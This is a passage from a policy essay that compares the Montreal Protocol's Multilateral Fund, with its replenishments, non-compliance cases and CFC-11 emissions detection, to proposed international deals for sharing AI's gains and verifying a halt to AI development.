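People who favor compensation can reply that the recipient needs assurance more than it needs the technology, and that a treaty could provide this by taking away the leading state's power to cut off access. Suppose a committee with the Fund's voting rules ran the service. If access continued until the committee voted to end it, the leader and its allies could not cut anyone off without the support of most of the recipients' representatives, though those representatives might also protect a state that was cheating. If access ended unless the committee voted to renew it, the leader's side could block the renewal. The default would therefore matter at least as much as the number of seats.

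The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a reason to prefer a vote to a larger payment. In his account, people are unfree if somebody else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind and never does so. A servant with a generous master is still at the master's mercy. Higher wages don't change that, but a rule that forces the master to answer to the servant helps. By this reasoning, a state with generous but revocable access to AI is dominated, and a say in the decision to revoke it would reduce the domination. Others would reply that governments routinely accept such dependence for oil or medicines, and that what matters is how likely a cut-off is and how much harm it would do.

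Nuclear fuel is a closer precedent than ozone, because the plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states that lose their commercial supply for political reasons. The reserve is meant to help states do without enrichment plants. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium, and it has since run its reactors on imported fuel. Iran insisted on its own plants through years of sanctions, saying it could not trust foreign suppliers.

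The Emirates had no enrichment industry to give up, much like a state that never competed in AI. Such a state already depends on foreign models, so guaranteed access would probably give it more control than it has now. Iran is more like a trailing state that has spent heavily on its own programme and has reason to distrust the supplier. A reactor runs for a year or more on one load of fuel, so its owner has time to look for another source if supplies stop, but a remote AI service can be cut off the same day. The guarantee would be stronger if several countries hosted copies of the model under joint supervision, so that no single government could switch them all off.

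A near-equal rival would probably not settle for being a customer with a guarantee. China has turned down American chips it was free to buy, and it would have even more reason to refuse such a deal if it had to close its own laboratories first. It might accept a joint institution in which it had an equal say over the most advanced systems, but the United States would then also have to give up sole control of its own AI.

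## Whether each side can trust the other to keep the deal

A guarantee of AI or money is worth little if the side that gave it can ignore it. Donors and recipients have made promises to each other through the Multilateral Fund since 1991, and both have broken some of them. The arrangement survived, probably because each side still wanted something from the other.

### What donors promised and what they paid

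The parties to the Montreal Protocol negotiate a new replenishment every three years, so donors have never promised money for the whole phase-out at once.

| Period | Replenishment |
|---|---|
| 1991–93 | Up to $240 million |
| 1994–96 | $455 million or $500 million (accounts differ) |
| 1997–99 | $540 million |
| 2021–23 | $540 million |
| 2024–26 | $965 million |
| 2027–29 | $695 million |

The higher figure for 1994–96 comes from Duval's law journal article *The Future of the Montreal Protocol* (1999). The lower one, which probably leaves out money carried over, comes from *Ambitious Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund for Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* by Dreyfus, Wei and colleagues (2023), who calculate that $455 million in 1994 was worth close to $1 billion in 2023. So after inflation, the record budget for 2024–26 was about the same size as the one thirty years earlier.

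Donors often paid late. By October 1994 they had paid $216 million of the $393 million they had pledged for 1991 to 1994, or 55%, and India threatened to leave the treaty unless they honored their commitments. But Duval also reports that the Fund had disbursed only $25 million of what it received, so slow projects were delaying the phase-out at least as much as missing contributions. She puts the share paid for 1991 to 1995 at around 88%, which suggests that much of the missing money arrived eventually. Russia and other former communist states, whose economies had collapsed, owed much of the rest.

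Governments disagree about whether a donor that fails to pay has broken the treaty. The United States has argued that contributions are not a legal obligation. Duval thinks they are, mainly because of the wording of Article 10. Under that article, contributions from industrial countries "shall" finance the Fund, while contributions by other parties "shall be encouraged". There would be no reason for this difference if the treaty merely encouraged industrial countries to pay too. In 1992 the parties failed to adopt a list of examples of non-compliance, largely because it included failure to pay.

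The question still comes up. When the European Union cited Article 10 in July 2026, Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) said the article "encourages" industrial countries to contribute, which is weaker than the article's actual wording.

Winning the legal argument would not help recipients much. Under the general law of treaties, a country harmed by a serious breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the state that broke it. But CFCs damage the ozone layer for every country, so India could not resume emitting them against only the defaulting donor. It could leave the treaty after four years as a party, with a year's notice, but it would then face the trade restrictions on non-parties. Duval expects publicity to work better, since most governments care about their reputations.

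### The 2026 replenishment

At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, with $360 million in new contributions and $335 million carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. The total is 28% below the $965 million that KT Press, a Rwandan news site, gives for the previous period. The new contributions are 24% below the $475 million that donors promised for 2021 to 2023.

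The parties' panel of experts had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, as allAfrica reported during the meeting. The agreed sum is 57% of the lower figure and 41% of the higher one.

Donors had been disputing the panel's method since July. The United States and Australia said the previous budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and New Zealand complained that overestimates left large sums unspent. Several donors wanted the panel to work from what countries actually consume, while the panel had measured cuts from the baseline set by the treaty. Suppose a country may use 100 tonnes of a chemical but uses only 70. If its limit falls by 10% to 90 tonnes, it doesn't need to reduce its use, but a calculation based on the limit would count 10 tonnes of cuts. Japan also doubted the panel's assumption that all 19 developing countries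 still outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it.

China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted the budget to match the panel's figure. Cuba and several island states argued that small countries face high fixed costs because they must train customs officers and technicians however little refrigerant they import. Rwanda's environment minister asked for "adequate and predictable" funding. According to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), many delegates said the agreed sum did not reflect what they would need. The Ozone Secretariat called the support "adequate".

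The donors have a reasonable case. The fund had $335 million left over, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). But unspent money does not prove that the original estimate was too high. Dreyfus and colleagues attribute $246 million left over from 2018 to 2020 to pandemic delays and a revised agreement with China, which had lost some of its funding. Developing countries also have to finish phasing out an older group of refrigerants, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), by 2030, and the panel expects them to need another $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion in the three years after that.

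Whichever side is right about the amount, the recipients accepted long-term limits in return for money that donors reconsider every three years.

### What recipients can do about it

Under the Article 5 clause agreed in London, a developing country can report that it can't meet its limits because it didn't get enough help. The parties must then consider its case before anyone can start non-compliance proceedings.

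Duval goes further, saying that those proceedings will not apply if the failure results from inadequate help, but the text guarantees only a delay, which the parties may extend. Even so, donors have to discuss a shortage of money, and they might prefer to pay rather than let consumption rise.

In 1996, China's government said that replacing CFCs in refrigerator production would cost $260 million and that it could not meet its commitments without more funding and technology. Meanwhile, its planners were aiming for a 30% increase in refrigerators that used CFCs. Developing countries can also vote together to block faster phase-outs, so donors who want stricter limits have a reason to keep paying.

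Developing countries can enforce payment by threatening to stop their cuts only while donors want further cuts. Suppose a rich country gains 10 and pays 1.5 in each year of a ten-year phase-out. If it withholds a payment and the poor country stops cutting in response, the rich country saves 1.5 and loses 10. In the last year, if the poor country has already closed its final factory, the rich country can keep the 1.5 without losing anything, unless the factory could reopen. The Protocol has rarely been near its last year because the parties kept adding chemicals to it. The Kigali Amendment gave developing countries new cuts to withhold when 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances were already gone.

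### Holding recipients to their side

The Fund reduced the donors' risk by paying in instalments. China's grant for closing its CFC production, for example, averaged about $14 million a year over eleven years. If China had broken the agreement early, donors could have stopped paying after losing a small part of the total.

The parties also set up a formal non-compliance procedure in 1992. One party can send the Secretariat a complaint about another, which can then reply. A group of parties called the Implementation Committee examines the case and reports to the annual meeting, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty. The parties have strongly preferred the first two. They did not suspend any party's trading rights until November 2025, when they barred North Korea from trading HCFCs with other parties.

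At the same meeting, the parties failed to agree on who should sit on the Implementation Committee. A dispute over a nomination from the Eastern European group held up the meeting, according to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental talks. The parties settled the dispute at an extraordinary meeting in July 2026. The Secretariat's head had hoped to avoid a vote, which would have been the first in the treaty's history.

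### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The most serious known breach came from the country that had received the most money from the Fund. Governments had reported that production of CFC-11 had almost ended by 2010. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012, probably because someone was making the chemical again.

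They calculated this from the amount of CFC-11 in the air. The atmosphere held roughly 5 million tonnes, of which about 2%, or 100,000 tonnes, breaks down every year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes in a year, 60,000 tonnes must have been emitted. Old refrigerators and insulating foam leak some CFC-11, but these leaks should not have been growing. Yet the decline in the atmosphere had slowed by half, which implied that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%.

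Measurements of the global total can't show where a gas comes from, so in 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used two stations downwind of China, on South Korea's Jeju Island and the Japanese island of Hateruma. They compared sudden rises in CFC-11 there with weather models that traced where the air had been. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, give or take 3,000, and most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase from eastern China explained 40% to 60% of the global rise, and the source of the rest remained unclear.

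The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The extra emissions alone equaled about 15% of the 45,000 tonnes the Fund had paid China to eliminate. Production must have been higher than emissions, because foam holds most of its CFC-11 for years.

The Fund's Executive Committee responded by reducing China's agreed funding by $252.7 million, which Dreyfus and colleagues describe as a financial penalty. This was more than the whole $150 million grant for closing CFC production, but China did not have to return any of that grant. The committee could impose the penalty because it had promised China more money for giving up other chemicals. It would have had much less leverage over a country that had already received its last instalment.

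By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008–12 level. Much of that fall came before the committee took the second of its two decisions on the case that December, so publicity and Chinese inspections probably did more than the loss of money. The case is still encouraging for the Protocol, because scientists detected the cheating without needing anyone's permission and it largely stopped within about a year of becoming public. But it had gone on for about five years before they reported it.

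### A gap that remains open

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a common refrigerant. It warms the climate 14,700 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment requires parties to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable. In 2020 a team led by Kieran Stanley estimated from atmospheric measurements that about 16,000 tonnes had escaped in 2018, whereas governments' reports implied only about 2,400.

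The parties were still discussing the discrepancy in November 2026. They asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged but did not require countries to share their measurements. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that lack them, partly because possible host countries worried about legal liability and control of their data. Rigby's team could trace the CFC-11 only because there were stations in the right places, and an illegal factory far from any station would be harder to find.

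A large gap between reported and measured emissions does not show which government is at fault, or whether that government knows its reports are wrong. Factories may be telling their government that they destroy gas they actually vent. Donors could hardly cut a country's funding on this evidence.

### Promises that come due after the race

Donors to the Fund paid while they still needed recipients to close factories. Many proposals for sharing AI's gains would have the winner pay after the race, when the other states have stopped racing or lost. A winner whose AI could improve itself might no longer need those states' cooperation, and they would have nothing like Article 5 to use against the winner. A state could threaten to reopen its laboratories, but those laboratories would be years behind.

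The deal faces a commitment problem because the leader may sincerely want to pay, and benefit from being believed today, yet have good reason to break its promise later. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that such problems can cause wars, because a declining state may prefer to fight now rather than rely on a stronger rival's restraint later. A trailing state in an AI race might similarly keep racing, or sabotage the leader's data centres, even when both governments know of a deal that would leave them better off.

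Doubt can be added to the two-country example by multiplying the payment *p* by *q*, the chance that it arrives. The state joins if

*qp* + *b* > *c*.

The poor country's cost *c* was 15 and its own benefit *b* was 10, so the promise has to be worth 5 to it. A promise of 20 is worth 5 if the country thinks there is a 25% chance it will be kept.

| Chance of payment | Promise needed to be worth 5 |
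|---|---|
| 100% | 5 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 25% | 20 |
| 5% | 100 |

At 5%, the rich country would have to promise everything it gains from the deal. A government that dislikes risk would want more than these sums.

The table may understate the problem because it treats the chance of payment as fixed, when a larger promise is more tempting to break. Suppose the rich country would lose 30 in trade and reputation by breaking a promise. It would pay 20 but not 100, so the poor country can believe only the smaller promise. In the earlier example of an AI race, a trailing state needed 71 to stop and a near-equal rival needed 395, before counting security. Those promises would be believable only if the winner would lose at least as much by defaulting.

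To keep the deal, the winner would have to be some twenty times as generous as the main donor governments are now, possibly towards a former rival. Those governments gave about a third of 1% of their national income in foreign aid in 2024, while a payment of 71 from an income of 1,000 is about 7%. The winner might still pay, because it would be rich and its citizens might feel they owed something to people elsewhere.

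The race may have no clear end, which is a better reason for hope. If shortages of power stations, factories or minerals slow the gains from AI, the leader will still need suppliers, customers and peaceful neighbors for decades. It would then pay in rounds, as the ozone donors did, and could lose something each time it defaulted. The commitment problem is worst if one state gains a large and permanent lead very quickly.

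### Ways to make the promise firmer

The leader could pay before the other state stops. The recipient would then have no doubt about being paid, but it could take the money and carry on. The leader may also not have enough money yet. If both states in the race example have an income of 100 today, paying a trailing state 71 in advance would take most of a year's income, and paying a near-equal rival 395 would take almost four years' worth. An advance could cover the cost of closing laboratories but probably not a share of gains that don't yet exist.

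Shares in AI companies avoid part of this difficulty, because their price already reflects what investors expect AI to earn. A state that held stakes in all the leading companies would not need to know which one would win. It could also sell if it began to doubt the arrangement. But the winner's government controls the law under which those companies operate. If it taxed away half of their profits, a 5% stake would pay only as much as a 2.5% stake would have before the tax. Seizing only foreigners' shares would cost its own citizens less. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after it invaded Ukraine. Any state asked to accept assets that a rival could seize or freeze would remember that, whether or not the freeze was justified.

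A third party could hold the money instead. The United States and Iran did this in January 1981, when neither trusted the other to go first in exchanging American hostages for frozen Iranian assets. Nearly $8 billion went into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank, and Algeria released the money once the hostages had left Iran. In 2023 the United States allowed $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue to move from South Korea to Qatar for humanitarian purchases. But after Hamas attacked Israel that October, American officials said they had reached an understanding with Qatar that Iran would not get the money for the time being.

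In 1981 the custodian had to stay neutral for a few hours or days. An AI fund might need a custodian that could resist the winner for decades. That custodian could hold only assets that already existed when the leader paid them in. The parties could divide the assets among several countries, but a winner powerful enough to ignore its own promise might be able to pressure all of them.

Staged release, in which the leader pays as the recipient closes its laboratories, is closest to how the Fund worked. Neither side has to trust the other with more than one step at a time. Suppose the recipient closes its laboratories in ten steps and receives 2 units after each, for a total of 20. If the leader stops paying, the recipient loses the payment for one step and can keep its remaining laboratories, while the leader keeps the rest of the money if the recipient stops closing them.

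Dividing the deal into steps works only if the steps stay small. One advance in AI could give the leader most of the deal's benefit before the fourth step, and the leader would then have little reason to make the other seven payments. The recipient's remaining laboratories would also be poor protection if they could no longer catch up. Both problems would be less serious if the leader halted as well, because the recipient could still threaten to restart its idle laboratories. That would give recipients leverage similar to what Article 5 provides, but each state would need to know that the other had stopped.

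### Checking that AI development has stopped

Most proposals for verifying an AI deal would monitor computing power, because training an AI system releases no long-lived gas that foreign scientists could measure. Advanced chips are physical objects made by a few companies, and Scholefield and colleagues cite a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling.

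How much this helps depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Scholefield and colleagues list proposed thresholds that differ by a factor of 10,000, from Miotti and Wasil's to that of the campaign group PauseAI. A leading chip of 2023 could perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice.

| Threshold (operations in training) | Proposed by | Chips needed to reach it in a month |
|---|---|---|
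| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 1 |
| 10²³ | Tolga Bilge | 100 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 1,000 |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI | 10,000 |

About 10,000 such chips and their cooling use as much electricity as 10,000 American homes, so inspectors would have a good chance of finding them. Nobody could reliably find one chip in an office. A lower threshold covers more of the dangerous work but is much harder to enforce. Better training methods also reduce the computing power a given system requires. A tenfold cut would let a project that needed 10,000 chips use 1,000. Some researchers therefore want to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, far more often than the parties to the Montreal Protocol have ever changed a limit.

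Inspectors would also have to tell forbidden work from permitted work. A data centre that is allowed to run finished models has the chips to train new ones. Researchers disagree on whether a threshold should count computing power used after the main training run, though this later work can make a model more capable.

A complete halt to training would be easier to check than a rule allowing safe projects to continue, because inspectors would only need to know what the chips are doing. Under a safety rule, they would also have to judge whether each model is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Small changes in how a tester words a question can alter the results, and nobody can anticipate every dangerous use.

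The largest difference from ozone is how quickly cheating could do harm. The treaty could survive five years of undetected CFC-11 emissions because the damage built up slowly and the ozone layer could still recover. In an AI race, a secret project might need only months to gain a decisive lead. Inspectors would probably need a permanent presence in known data centres, records of where every advanced chip went, and informants who could report hidden data centres. Governments that hesitate to host an air-monitoring station because of the data it collects would find these measures much harder to accept.

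Inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation if a state that is caught loses a valuable payment. Suppose a trailing state has agreed to stop in exchange for a payment of 71 but could secretly continue, with a 5% chance of gaining 900. If nobody catches it, the state keeps the 71 and gains another 45 on average. If inspectors find the project before it succeeds, the state loses the 71. The state does better by complying as long as the chance of being caught is above 39%.

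That calculation assumes the state is certain it will receive the 71. If it sees only a 25% chance that the promise will be kept, it expects to lose about 18 from getting caught, and inspectors would need a 72% chance of finding the project to deter it. A leader whose promises other states doubt therefore needs much better inspections.
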